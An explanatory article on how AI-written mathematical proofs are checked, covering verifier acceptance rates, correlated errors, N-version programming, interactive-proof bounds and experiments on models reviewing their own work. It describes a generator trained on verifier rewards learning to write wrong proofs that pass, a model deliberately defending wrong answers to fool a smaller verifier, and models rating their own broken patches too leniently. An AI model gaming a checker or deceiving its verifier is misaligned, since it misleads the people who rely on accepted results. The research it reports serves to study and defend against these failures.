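# Independent checking of AI-generated mathematical proofs

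## What it means to check a proof independently

A mathematical proof is an argument showing that a statement must be true, given assumptions that its readers already accept. Traditionally, people wrote proofs and other people, such as journal referees, checked them. Large language models, AI systems that learn to write from very large amounts of text, now produce proofs quickly, including some for previously unsolved research problems. In October 2026, the AI company OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers at once, which prompted Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post on how far to trust such work. In *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research*, Liu (2026) describes verification as the step that takes the most effort, because papers now appear much faster than people can referee them.

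Other AI models do much of the checking, as do programs that verify proofs written as code. Independent checking means, at a minimum, that the checker did not write the proof. A second copy of the model that wrote the proof can technically meet that minimum, but it may well make the same mistakes.

### Prose, code and final answers

About a century ago, David Hilbert defined a proof as a list of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom of logic or a statement B that follows from two earlier entries, A and "A implies B". A machine can check such a list without understanding the subject. But Nesterov (2026), in *Can AI truly prove anything?*, knows of no mathematician who ever tried to submit an article written that way.

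Mathematicians submit proofs written in prose with formulas. They leave out routine algebra and elementary deductions to keep the text readable, as *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) notes, and readers fill them in. Philosophers dispute whether such a text is only an abbreviated formal proof. *Epistemic Value of Proof* describes two lines of objection: that prose proofs carry knowledge of the subject matter that strings of symbols lack, and that prose and formal proofs must meet different requirements to succeed. Whoever is right, a person or model checking prose must judge whether each omission is harmless.

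A formal proof leaves no such gaps. Most AI-written formal proofs are in Lean, a programming language whose small core program, the kernel, accepts or rejects each step. *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers* (2025) describes a procedure in which a human confirms that a prose proof and a formal proof have the same premises and conclusion, and the software confirms every inference in the formal one. If both checks succeed, the formal proof is valid, but the prose proof may still be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, argue that autoformalisation, the machine translation of prose into code, can fail to add any support for the original argument because the translation may not preserve its meaning.

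A correct final answer is even weaker evidence. Cancelling the sixes in 16/64 gives the correct answer, 1/4, but the method is invalid. Many tests of AI mathematical ability compare only the final answer with an answer key, so they would give this full marks. For that reason, *The Open Proof Corpus* (2025), a study of AI-written proofs, scores the answer and the argument separately. In research, the task is often to prove a given statement, so there is only the argument to check.

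### Generators, verifiers and critics

The generator is the model that writes a proof. A verifier is any person, model or program that accepts or rejects the proof, and a critic is a verifier that also writes out its objections. Rethlas, the system in *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (2026), has a generator and a critic, both of which are agents (models with tools and instructions for a task). The generator drafts a proof, and the critic either accepts it or returns feedback, which the generator uses to revise the proof. According to Liu, who worked on the system, the critic lists critical errors and gaps separately, and a proof passes only when both lists are empty.

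A verifier's true acceptance rate is the share of correct proofs that it accepts. Its false acceptance rate, which most papers call the false positive rate, is the share of wrong proofs that it accepts. Judging a verifier requires both rates, because one that accepts every proof has a perfect true acceptance rate, and one that rejects every proof has a false acceptance rate of zero. Liu defines the goal for a strict referee as rejecting as many wrong proofs as possible while keeping the share of correct proofs rejected below a small limit.

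Someone who uses the accepted proofs cares most about precision, the share of them that are correct. If the generator is right with probability $p$, and the verifier has true acceptance rate $T$ and false acceptance rate $F$, then

$$\text{precision} = \frac{pT}{pT + (1-p)F}.$$

Say a generator writes 100 proofs and 40 are correct. The verifier accepts 36 of the 40 correct proofs ($T$ = 90%) and 12 of the 60 wrong ones ($F$ = 20%). Of the 48 accepted proofs, 36 are correct, so precision is 75%. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) defines verifier gain as precision minus the generator's success rate. In this example the gain is 35 percentage points. This is how much a user's success rate would rise, in the long run, if they discarded each rejected proof and asked the generator for another until one passed.

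### A wrong proof that reads well

One claim about infinite sums is that if all the terms $a_n$ are positive and their sum converges (adds up to a finite number), then $n \cdot a_n$ tends to 0.

> Suppose $n \cdot a_n$ does not tend to 0. Then there is a number $c > 0$ such that $n \cdot a_n \geq c$ for infinitely many $n$. For these $n$ we have $a_n \geq c/n$. So the sum of the $a_n$ is at least the sum of $c/n$, which diverges. This contradicts the assumption that the sum converges.

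The claim is false. Let $a_n = 1/n$ when $n$ is a perfect square and $a_n = 1/n^2$ otherwise. The terms at perfect squares sum to $1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + \dots = \pi^2/6$, and the remaining terms sum to less than that, so the series converges, to about 2.21. But $n \cdot a_n = 1$ at every perfect square, so $n \cdot a_n$ does not tend to 0.

The error is in the fourth sentence of the proof. The inequality $a_n \geq c/n$ holds for infinitely many $n$, but the proof sums $c/n$ as though it held for all large $n$. In the counterexample, the inequality holds with $c = 1$ only when $n$ is a square, and the sum of $1/n$ over the squares is finite. The argument does show that $n \cdot a_n$ cannot stay above a fixed positive number from some point on. *Some open problems concerning the convergence of positive series* (2012) gives the stronger theorem that $n \cdot a_n$ tends to 0 "in density", meaning that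 the exceptional positions make up a vanishing share of all positions.

The false claim also closely resembles a true one. In 1827 Olivier argued that a series with decreasing positive terms converges exactly when $n \cdot a_n$ tends to 0. Abel refuted one direction with the terms $1/((n+2)\ln(n+2))$, for which $n \cdot a_n$ tends to 0 but the sum diverges. *Almost Supermartingale Extensions of Olivier's Theorem* (2026) recounts that the other direction, now named after Olivier, is correct. If the terms decrease and the sum converges, then $n \cdot a_n$ tends to 0.

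PlanetMath's *convergent series where not only $a_n$ but also $na_n$ tends to 0* has a short proof. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, convergence gives a position $m$ after which any run of consecutive terms, $a_{m+1} + \dots + a_{m+p}$, adds up to less than $\varepsilon/2$. The last term is the smallest, so $p \cdot a_{m+p} < \varepsilon/2$. Taking $p = m$ gives $m \cdot a_{2m} < \varepsilon/2$, and since the terms decrease, $m \cdot a_{m+p} < \varepsilon/2$ for every $p \geq m$. Adding the two inequalities gives $(m+p) \cdot a_{m+p} < \varepsilon$ for every $p \geq m$. Both inequalities rely on the terms decreasing, and the argument fails without that assumption.

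Suppose a verifier shares the writer's habit of reading "infinitely many $n$" as "all large $n$". Checking the flawed proof line by line, it confirms that if a sequence of positive numbers does not tend to 0, infinitely many of its terms exceed some positive $c$, and that $a_n \geq c/n$ follows for those $n$. It then confirms that the sum of $c/n$ diverges, because it is a multiple of the harmonic series. It might also test a few cases, such as $1/n^2$ and $1/2^n$, but the series that come to mind first are decreasing, and the claim holds for those. The verifier accepts the proof, and ten more with the same habit would too. A verifier that asks which $n$ the last sum runs over finds the error at once.

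### Four kinds of error

The flawed proof above contains a false step. *Failure Modes of Large Language Models on Research-Level Mathematics* (Banerjee and Bhattacharjee, 2026) describes a more advanced case from First Proof, a set of ten questions that mathematicians took from their own unpublished research. One question concerned a probability measure from quantum field theory. An AI-written answer asserted that this measure is equivalent to a simpler, Gaussian one, and called that "a fundamental result". The claim is false in three dimensions, the setting of the question, but the rest of the answer follows correctly from it.

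Other proofs are missing a necessary step. Someone might argue for the series claim by saying that $n \cdot a_n$ tends to some limit $L$, and that if $L$ were positive, $a_n$ would be at least $L/(2n)$ for all large $n$ and the sum would diverge, so $L = 0$. Each inference is sound, but nothing shows that the limit exists, and in the counterexample it does not. In a First Proof question on geometry, an AI-written answer smoothed a surface near each of its corners but never showed that the local smoothings fit together. Some missing steps are easy to supply and others are impossible, so a verifier that finds one still has to work out which kind it is. Phrases like "clearly" are a warning sign. *QED* (An, Ye and colleagues, 2026), an account of an open-source system for writing proofs, describes models using such phrases to skip the hardest part of an argument while spelling out the easy parts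 in full.

Errors about the literature include misquoted theorems and citations of theorems that do not exist. For example, "By Olivier's theorem, $n \cdot a_n$ tends to 0" cites a real theorem but omits the condition that $a_n$ is decreasing. A verifier can miss both kinds of error by reading only the proof, however carefully. To catch them, the verifier has to find the source, compare the wording and check that every condition holds in the case at hand.

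Finally, a proof can be correct but answer a different question. If it opens with "let $a_n$ be a decreasing sequence of positive numbers", what follows may be a flawless proof of Olivier's theorem rather than of the original problem. An and colleagues list some forms of changed problem statement, including an altered quantifier ("for some" in place of "for all"), a stronger assumption and a weaker conclusion. A verifier can detect the change only if it has the problem in its original wording.

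### Degrees of separation

There is no separation when a model reviews its proof in the same session, with the whole conversation that produced it still in view. The next degree of separation is a fresh context. Song (2026), in *Cross-Context Review*, defines this strictly as a new session that contains the finished work and a standard review prompt, but not the earlier conversation, the intermediate reasoning or even the instructions that the generator received. That is too strict for proofs, because the checker needs to see the problem that the proof is meant to solve. *The Elephant-Goldfish Model for software design review* (2026) makes a similar point about software, where a reviewer who cannot see a requirement may be unable to judge correctly whether a design meets it. An and colleagues give their verifier only the original problem and the finished proof, which is the sensible reading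 of "fresh context" for mathematics.

Both arrangements are self-verification, since the same model writes and checks the proof. In same-family verification, the checker is a related model, such as a larger or smaller version, and in cross-family verification it comes from a different line of models. What counts as a separate family is partly a convention. Lu and colleagues count a base model (one that has only learned to predict text) and the version later trained to follow instructions as two families, although the second was developed from the first. A "cross-family" pair in their sense can therefore share most of its training. Models from rival companies may also have learned from many of the same textbooks and papers.

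A formal checker such as Lean's kernel has no learned reading habits, while a human expert has habits acquired in a different way from an AI model's.

### Three causes of bias

A verifier may be too lenient because it has seen the generator's reasoning. Suppose the generator's notes on the series problem say "so $a_n \geq c/n$ for large $n$", but the finished proof says "for infinitely many $n$". A verifier that has read the notes may misread the proof as saying "for large $n$". This is anchoring, the pull of earlier information on a later judgement. A verifier may also be too lenient because it treats the work as its own and defends it, whether or not it has seen any of the drafting. Common training can also give the generator and verifier the same blind spot, even if neither has seen the other's reasoning. This leads to shared error, where both make the same mistake more often than would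 happen by chance.

The usual remedies change more than one of these causes at once, so it is hard to tell why a remedy works. Song expects a fresh session to help both because it contains no earlier decisions to anchor on and because nobody tells the reviewer that it produced the work. An experimenter could separate these two effects by telling a fresh session that it wrote the proof, or by labelling a model's own proof as a student's. Showing the generator's notes to an unrelated model would test the effect of exposure with little contribution from the other two causes.

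| Who checks | Exposure to the reasoning | Treating the work as one's own | Common training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, same session | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Same model, fresh context | Gone | Gone, unless a label or the style gives the author away | Remains |
| Related model | Gone if it sees only problem and proof | Probably gone | Mostly remains |
| Unrelated model | Gone if it sees only problem and proof | Gone | Weaker, by an unknown amount |
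| Formal checker | Gone for the steps | Gone for the steps | Gone for the steps |
| Human expert | Gone if the expert sees only problem and proof | Gone, unless the expert guided the work | Much weaker |

Using a different model to check a proof does not by itself limit the checker's exposure to the generator's reasoning. An unrelated model that receives the full reasoning along with the proof can still be anchored by it, and so can a professor who first reads the generator's summary of why the argument works. Liu therefore makes it a design rule that a checking agent should start without the solver's reasoning trace.

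The entries for the formal checker apply only to the steps of a proof. In the series example, the kernel would reject the flawed argument because no valid rule leads from "infinitely many $n$" to a bound on the whole sum. But somebody has to write the claim in Lean first. If the generator writes it and adds the assumption that the terms decrease, the kernel will accept a valid proof of Olivier's theorem, and a careless reader will take the original claim as proved. All three causes of bias can recur when a model judges whether the formal statement matches the prose. Xena similarly describes Lean code as an important signal, but says readers need to run some tests before relying on code written by an AI.

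Human experts' training also overlaps with that of language models, which learned their mathematics largely from what people wrote, so both can make the same mistakes. For example, students confused "infinitely many" with "all large" long before language models existed.

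## What probability theory says about adding checkers

### What one verifier adds

Suppose a generator is right 30% of the time and writes 100 proofs, 30 correct and 70 wrong. A verifier that accepts 90% of correct proofs passes 27 of the 30. If its false acceptance rate is 20%, it also passes 14 of the 70 wrong ones, so precision is 27/41, or about 66%. If its false acceptance rate is 50%, it passes 35 wrong proofs and precision drops to 27/62, about 44%. In terms of the generator's success rate $p$ and the two acceptance rates $T$ and $F$, the verifier gain is

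$$\text{gain} = \frac{p(1-p)(T-F)}{pT + (1-p)F}.$$

The gain is 36 percentage points in the first case and 14 in the second. It is zero whenever $T = F$, so a verifier that accepts 90% of correct proofs and 90% of wrong ones adds nothing. The gain is negative if wrong proofs pass more often than correct ones.

Precision can also be calculated from odds. The odds that a proof is correct are 30 to 70 among all proofs and $T/F$ times as high among accepted ones. Here $T/F$ is 4.5. With the same verifier on harder problems, where the generator is right only 3% of the time, the odds are 3 to 97 before checking and 13.5 to 97 among accepted proofs. Precision is then 12%, so about seven in eight accepted proofs are wrong.

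Lu and colleagues warn against judging a verifier by its accuracy, the share of its verdicts that are right. In the example with $F$ = 20%, the verifier gives 83 right verdicts out of 100: it accepts 27 correct proofs and rejects 56 wrong ones. A stricter verifier that accepts only 15 of the correct proofs and 2 of the wrong ones also gives 83 right verdicts, but its precision is 88%. Getting an accepted proof takes longer with the stricter verifier, because it accepts one proof in six instead of two in five.

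Lu and colleagues tested whether the gain predicts real improvements by pairing 12 models in all 144 combinations and letting the generator try each problem until the verifier accepted, up to ten times. Pairs with a larger calculated gain did improve more, and the match was closer as the limit on attempts rose from three to ten. But the gain equals the long-run improvement only if the problems are about equally hard for the generator. Suppose the generator solves half the problems 60% of the time and never solves the other half. Its overall success rate is still 30%, and the precision over one round of proofs is still 66%. With unlimited attempts, however, the verifier eventually accepts a proof for every problem. The accepted proof is correct 87% of the time on the solvable half and never on the other half, so 44% of the proofs the user receives are correct.

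### Adding a second verifier

Now add a second verifier with the same rates ($T$ = 90%, $F$ = 20%) and keep only the proofs that both accept. If their errors are independent, both accept a wrong proof with probability $0.2 \times 0.2 = 4\%$. If the correlation between their verdicts on wrong proofs is $\rho$, the probability is

$$F^2 + \rho F(1-F).$$

For $\rho = 0.5$ this is $0.04 + 0.5 \times 0.16 = 12\%$. Replacing $F$ with $T$ gives the probability that both checkers accept a correct proof, which is $0.81 + 0.5 \times 0.09 = 85.5\%$. Precision is then $0.3 \times 0.855 / (0.3 \times 0.855 + 0.7 \times 0.12)$, or about 75%.

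| Verifiers | Accept a correct proof | Accept a wrong proof | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 90% | 20% | 66% |
| Two, independent errors | 81% | 4% | 90% |
| Two, correlation 0.5 | 85.5% | 12% | 75% |
| Two that always agree | 90% | 20% | 66% |

If two verifiers each accept 20% of wrong proofs and their errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second accepts 60% of the wrong proofs that the first accepted. A false acceptance rate measured on unfiltered proofs is therefore a poor predictor of how often a verifier will accept wrong proofs that have already passed another check.

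The effect of adding verifiers depends on how their errors overlap. A correlation of 0.5 can arise when 10% of wrong proofs pass every verifier, 40% pass none, and each verifier independently accepts each of the rest with probability 20%. Suppose correct proofs have the same correlation, with 45% passing every verifier, 5% passing none, and each verifier independently accepting each of the rest with probability 90%. Requiring a third verifier to agree then raises precision from 75% to 77%. Precision falls after that, to 73% with ten verifiers, because each new one rejects some more correct proofs while the wrong proofs that pass every verifier remain. Two independent verifiers reach 90%, which is higher than any number of these correlated verifiers can reach. Majority voting would keep many of the correct proofs that a unanimous rule rejects, but would still accept the 10% of wrong proofs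 that pass every verifier.

Computer code shows a similar pattern. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026), Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues had twelve language models write programs for 224 problems and took majority votes among the programs. Votes of three programs achieved 43% of the reliability gain that would have been possible if the programs had failed independently, and votes of five achieved 44%. When a single model wrote all the versions, the figure was below 30%.

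Verifiers can have correlated errors even if they have nothing in common. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, proved this for programs whose authors work separately, and the argument carries over to verifiers. Let $\theta(x)$ be the chance that a randomly chosen verifier accepts the wrong proof $x$. Two verifiers chosen separately both accept $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all wrong proofs, this is

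$$E[\theta^2] = F^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta),$$

where $F$ is the average of $\theta$. The variance is zero only if every wrong proof is equally hard to catch, apart from a set of proofs that has probability zero. In practice some errors are subtler than others, so some correlation is to be expected. It follows that correlated verdicts from two models are not enough to show that common training gave them the same blind spot. To show that, an experimenter would have to compare them with verifiers trained differently, on the same proofs.

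Eckhardt and Lee also doubt that a single correlation coefficient can describe such dependence. It is enough for two verifiers, but it doesn't determine the joint acceptance rate for three or more, so the example above also had to specify how many proofs fool every verifier.

### Knight and Leveson's experiment

Software engineers relied on separate authorship long before AI could write programs. In N-version programming, several teams write a program from the same specification, all the versions run together, and the majority answer is used. Estimates of the method's reliability assumed that the versions would fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) is the classic test of that assumption.

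Twenty-seven students, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program that uses radar data to decide whether to launch an interceptor missile. They worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program first had to pass a different set of 200 random tests, so that the tests would not remove the same faults from all of them. Knight and Leveson then ran the programs on a million random inputs and recorded a failure whenever any of a program's 241 outputs differed from the corresponding output of a carefully tested reference program.

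Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. This happened on 1,255 inputs, about 100 standard deviations above the prediction. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

Some of the shared faults resemble mathematical errors. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles, which is fine in exact arithmetic but not at limited precision. More than one programmer tested whether three points lie on a line by checking for an angle of zero, and forgot that 180 degrees also counts. In a preliminary analysis, all the common faults involved programs from both universities, so the teaching at one of them cannot explain the faults. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder for everyone.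 They also suggest that testing may catch the slips peculiar to one programmer and miss the common misconceptions. If that is right, the errors that get past one verifier would be harder for the next to catch, as in the calculation above.

Algirdas Avizienis, who had helped to introduce N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that:

- the programmers were students following no prescribed development method;
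- 200 acceptance tests were too few;
- the program was too small to allow much variety;
- their own study at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), with six programs, had found hardly any identical faults.

Nearly five years after the first results, the experimenters answered their critics in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*. They pointed out that the UCLA study had counted identical faults, but a vote depends on whether programs fail on the same input, which different faults can also cause. The UCLA publications reported no test of independence. The experimenters' own programs failed on 0.07% of inputs on average, a lower rate than any that the UCLA group had published. The students had tested their programs themselves before the 200 acceptance tests, which served only to confirm that the programs were fit for the experiment. The UCLA programmers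 had less freedom to write different programs, because their 64-page specification dictated many of the algorithms. A NASA-led study of 20 programs from four universities, in which one of the critics took part, had also rejected independence.

The reply answers the claim that better methods had already produced independent failures well. It does not settle what would happen with professional programmers or much larger programs, and Knight and Leveson had limited their conclusion to the problem they studied. They also did not say that redundancy was useless, and groups of three versions failed on only 0.004% of inputs, far less often than single programs. In their review of the field, *Modelling software design diversity*, Littlewood, Popov and Strigini (2001) similarly conclude that using several versions can be expected to help, but that the size of the benefit depends on how dependent the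 failures are, which is hard to assess.

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. They used the 1986 specification and varied the model, the software that runs it and the programming language. Of 69 attempts, 48 produced a program that passed the acceptance tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, against a prediction of 115 under independence. Many had made the same geometric mistake, computing the circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle containing them. (For a triangle with an obtuse angle, the smallest circle has the longest side as its diameter and does not pass through the third point.)

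Ron and colleagues nevertheless recommend the method, because majority votes among three programs cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. Much of that improvement came from outvoting one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of the individual failures. The worst groups of three still failed on 419 inputs. Voting removed the unusual errors, but not mistakes that two of the three programs shared.

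None of these programmers was checking anyone's work, whereas a proof verifier reads the generator's argument, which may make an error easier to spot or lead the verifier to repeat it. The experiments show that separate authorship does not guarantee independent errors, but estimating how strongly proof verifiers' errors are correlated requires other data.

### Generators that learn to pass

The false acceptance rate, treated so far as a fixed number, is an average over the wrong proofs that a particular generator writes, so it can change even if the verifier does not.

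Suppose a verifier catches every error except inferring that a statement holds for all large $n$ because it holds for infinitely many $n$. If this error accounts for 20% of the generator's wrong proofs, the false acceptance rate is 20%. If the generator is then trained with a reward for each accepted proof, wrong proofs with this error are rewarded as much as correct ones, while other wrong proofs get no reward, so training favours the error. Suppose that this eventually becomes the only error in every wrong proof, and the generator is still right 30% of the time. The false acceptance rate is now 100%. If the verifier accepts 90% of correct proofs, precision is 27/97, or 28%, which is lower than the 30% without a verifier. Retesting the verifier on the original proofs would still give a false acceptance rate of 20%.

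Selection can cause a similar problem without any training. Suppose a generator cannot prove a certain theorem but makes 20 attempts, and the verifier accepts each wrong proof independently with probability 20%. The chance that it accepts at least one is $1 - 0.8^{20}$, about 99%. A person who sees an accepted proof without knowing about the other 19 attempts will have far too much confidence in it.

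Adding a second verifier makes the reward harder to exploit, but the generator can still learn to write incorrect proofs that both verifiers accept. A verifier that is not used in training or selection is more useful as a final check, provided that it misses different errors from the verifiers that are.

### A bound that holds for every strategy

The theory of interactive proofs, a branch of computer science, asks for more than a good average. A prover with unlimited computing power tries to convince a verifier with limited power, which can ask questions and make random choices. Completeness means that the verifier will probably accept a true claim from an honest prover. Soundness means that for every false claim, and every strategy $P^*$ that a prover might use,

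$$\Pr[\text{the verifier accepts}] \leq \delta,$$

where $\delta$ is a small number fixed in advance. An average false acceptance rate describes one generator on one collection of problems. This bound also covers a prover that knows the verifier's weaknesses and does everything it can to exploit them.

Freivalds' test for matrix multiplication shows how a verifier can achieve this. Suppose a prover claims that $AB = C$. The verifier picks a vector $r$ of random zeros and ones and compares $A(Br)$ with $Cr$, which for large matrices takes much less work than multiplying $A$ by $B$. If the claim is false, $AB - C$ has a nonzero entry, say in column $j$. Hold the other entries of $r$ fixed. Switching $r_j$ from 0 to 1 changes the matching entry of $(AB - C)r$, so the error can go undetected for at most one of the two values. A wrong $C$ therefore passes one test with probability at most 1/2,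 and five tests with probability at most 1/32. These bounds hold however the prover chooses $C$, as long as it cannot predict $r$. The verifier makes the tests independent by drawing a new $r$ each time, whereas the failures of the programs in Knight and Leveson's experiment were not independent.

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, extend the idea to a person questioning a language model. The person keeps a score that starts at 1, and rejects the claim as soon as any check fails. Each passed check multiplies the score by $1/\bar q$, where

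$$\bar q = 1 - c(1-q).$$

Here $c$ is a lower bound on the chance that the person carries out the check correctly, and $q$ is an upper bound on the chance that a false claim passes when they do. The person accepts once the score reaches $1/\delta$. If the claim is false, the expected score never rises from one check to the next, whatever the model answers. The probability that the score ever reaches $1/\delta$ is then at most $\delta$, by Ville's inequality.

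Sometimes the number of checks needed is impractical. In one of the paper's examples, a conference schedule must meet 100 requirements, such as no speaker being in two rooms at once. If the schedule breaks one requirement, a random check misses the problem 99% of the time. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a person who carries out each check correctly 90% of the time would need more than 300 passed checks to bring $\delta$ down to 5%. A long proof with one false step is hard to check for much the same reason. A proof with a missing step is worse, because a reader who checks lines at random can't select a line that was left out.

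Extra checks also create more chances to reject a true claim. In an example of checking a matrix product, with assumed rates of human error, five rounds of Freivalds' test limit the chance of accepting a false claim to 3.3%, but the chance of accepting a true claim could be as low as 91%.

Zhang and colleagues would let a language model do the checking only if no prover, whatever it tried, could push the model's rate of accepting false claims above a known limit. They argue that good average performance is not enough because it can hide systematic failures, such as a preference for longer answers, that a prover could exploit. They had Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 defend deliberately wrong answers to 198 multiple-choice science questions, with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier. Haiku accepted 6.1% of the wrong answers, and 9.1% when Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller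 model and that the defence should stay convincing. The difference could be due to chance, and the experiment tested only two strategies, so another might succeed much more often.

The averages also varied across tasks. When Sonnet answered the same science questions honestly, Haiku accepted 15% of its wrong first answers and 67% of its correct ones without any change. On harder questions from a test called Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of the wrong first answers and only 25% of the correct ones. By the formula at the start of this section, Haiku's gain on these questions was negative.

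A program that checks every step exactly, such as Lean's kernel, can meet the stricter condition, but only for the statement as written in code. The difference matters most when a generator can revise and resubmit. The guarantee in Zhang and colleagues' paper covers one review of one fixed claim, and a revised answer starts a new review. With $\delta$ = 5%, the chance of accepting at least one of ten wrong answers could be as high as 50%. If the kernel works correctly, it never accepts an invalid formal proof, however many times the generator tries.

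## Experiments in which a model reviews its own work

A model has the same training in every session, so if it reliably finds an error in one setup and misses the same error in another, the setup caused the difference. Experiments that use a single model cannot vary the training shared by prover and checker, but they can measure the other two causes of bias: exposure to earlier reasoning, and treating the work as one's own.

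Several of these experiments use the way chat models receive text. The model receives a conversation as one document divided into labelled turns. User turns hold what a person or program sends, and assistant turns hold what the model has written so far. An experimenter can put any text in either kind of turn, so an assistant turn can contain text the model never wrote.

### The same error in two places

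In *Self-Correction Bench*, Tsui (2025) gave models the same wrong answer in two layouts. In one, the wrong answer was in the assistant turn, and the model continued from there. In the other, the user's message contained both the question and the wrong answer, and the model replied. When the question was what 1 + 1 equals and the wrong answer was "The answer is 3", one model ended its turn without comment in the first layout but corrected the user at some length in the second.

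Tsui measures the gap as

$$\text{blind spot} = 1 - \frac{A_{\text{own}}}{A_{\text{outside}}},$$

where $A_{\text{own}}$ and $A_{\text{outside}}$ are the shares of items on which the model reaches the right final answer in each layout. On a set of school word problems, for example, Claude Sonnet 4 recovered from 97.4% of errors in the user's message and 65.5% of errors in its own turn, a blind spot of 33%. Across 14 openly available models that do not reason at length before answering, the average blind spot was 64.5%.

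The test items came from three sets: 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school word problems into which another model had inserted a mistake, and 448 harder problems with genuine errors from AI-written solutions. One of the harder problems asks in how many ways five Democrats, five Republicans and one independent can sit around a circular table with each party together. The wrong solution counts 5!/2 = 60 orders for the members of each large party instead of 5! = 120, and so arrives at 7,200 instead of 28,800. These are the average shares of right final answers for the 14 models:

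| Items | Error in the model's own turn | Error in the user's message | Own turn, with "Wait" added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial questions | 50% | 91% | 96% |
| School word problems | 18% | 88% | 80% |
| Harder problems | 20% | 62% | 50% |

For the last column, Tsui added the word "Wait" after the error and let the model continue. This reduced the blind spot by 89.3%, so the models were already able to correct most of these errors but had not been doing so. Because every item contained an error, the experiment did not measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a correct answer.

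Reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem at length before answering, had little or no blind spot. Qwen3-32B can run with or without this reasoning. When the error was in its own turn, it averaged 89% correct answers with reasoning and 4.5% without. Adding "Wait" raised its average without reasoning to 79%.

Tsui attributes the difference to training examples. In five common collections used to teach models to follow instructions, the median example contained no correcting words such as "wait" or "hold on". In two large collections written by reasoning models, the median was 30 in one and 170 in the other. Training a small model, Llama-3.1-8B, further on 5,306 examples from one of these collections cut its blind spot by 76%. More than 98% of those examples had nothing to do with mathematics, so the model presumably learned to correct itself rather than learning new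 mathematics.

Tsui also altered the internal states of two small models. He computed the average difference between a model's internal state when an error was in its own turn and its state when the error came from the user, then subtracted a multiple of that difference while the model processed an error in its own turn. On the school problems, this raised Llama-3.1-8B's share of correct answers from 2% to 31%, while a random change of the same size had almost no effect. "Wait" hardly moved the internal state in this direction, so it seems to work in some other way.

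The blind spot is a poor estimate of how a verifier would perform, because nobody in this experiment asked the model to check anything. A user who sends a question with an answer attached is in effect inviting a comment, while a model that has just finished its answer has no particular reason to continue. The two layouts differ both in where the error appears and in whose turn it is, so Tsui limits the claim to conversational role and does not extend it to authorship.

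### Errors that the models made themselves

The 64.5% figure comes from errors that someone else supplied. Tsui also gave three small models their own wrong answers, this time in a user's message. The models reached the right answer in only 4.3% to 10.8% of cases, depending on the model and the collection of problems. Leaving out the olympiad-level problems in one collection raised the range there to between 10% and 13%.

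This result is more relevant to proof checking, because a verifier has to find the generator's own errors. Tsui treats it as a lower bound on the share of its own errors that a model had the knowledge to catch. The model may be unable to recognise the other 90% or so in any layout, as one would expect if the same training produced both the errors and the model's judgement of them.

A verifier that rejected only one wrong proof in ten would be no help if it also rejected one correct proof in ten. Real verifiers may well do better, because Tsui counted only cases in which the model reached the right answer, and a verifier can reject a proof without being able to repair it. The three models were also far weaker than those that now write research mathematics.

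### Asking for an audit

In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Chen, Su and colleagues (2026) planted a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96, in a model's own reasoning and then told the model to check that reasoning for errors. In other versions, they put the identically worded claim in a user's message, a calculator's output, or a block labelled as stored memory. Another model judged whether the reply explicitly rejected the claim.

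Llama-3.3-70B never rejected the arithmetic errors when the claim appeared only in its own reasoning, but it rejected 87% of them when the claim also appeared as stored memory. Chen and colleagues tested 12 combinations of model and task. The best placement of the claim produced a statistically significant increase in 10 of them, ranging from 23 to 93 percentage points.

Repeating a claim also shows the model where to look, which could explain the whole effect. To test this, Chen and colleagues repeated the claim inside the model's own reasoning, and the rate rose by only 7 points. Presenting the repeated claim as memory added another 47 points. General warnings did little. Telling Qwen2.5-72B that its previous thoughts might contain errors lowered its rate from 17% to 3%.

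The models often worked out the right value anyway, and changing the label made no significant difference to their final answers. It did change whether they mentioned the error. This matters more when the task is to review a proof than when it is to find an answer, because a critic that silently corrects a faulty step and raises no objection has accepted a wrong proof.

Chen and colleagues used only 30 tasks per combination, and selected tasks on which the model had already let the error pass. They also knew which claim was wrong and could single it out. A person checking a new proof would have to find the wrong claim before they could do the same.

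### An earlier turn and a named author

*Self-Attribution Bias* (Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues, 2026) compared verdicts on both correct and incorrect work. Models wrote patches, or small changes to code, for real software problems from the SWE-bench benchmark, whose tests show whether a patch works. The models then rated the correctness of the patches on a ten-point scale in three layouts. In the baseline, the patch was in a user message in a fresh context. In the second, it was in an earlier assistant turn, and the user asked for a rating as a follow-up. In the third, the patch and the rating were in the same assistant turn.

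The measure, AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen working patch gets a higher rating than a randomly chosen broken one, with ties counting as half. It was 0.99 in a fresh context, 0.92 with the patch in an earlier turn and 0.89 with the patch in the same turn. The drop came mostly from higher ratings for broken patches, so a pass mark chosen using fresh-context ratings would let through more broken patches when they appear in an earlier turn.

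In the earlier-turn layout, the model could see its patch but not the reasoning that had produced it. Seeing the reasoning is therefore unlikely to explain the drop, which probably occurred because the model treated the work as its own. GPT-5, which rated its own patches in this comparison, is a reasoning model, so Tsui's finding that reasoning models have a small blind spot does not show that they judge their own work impartially.

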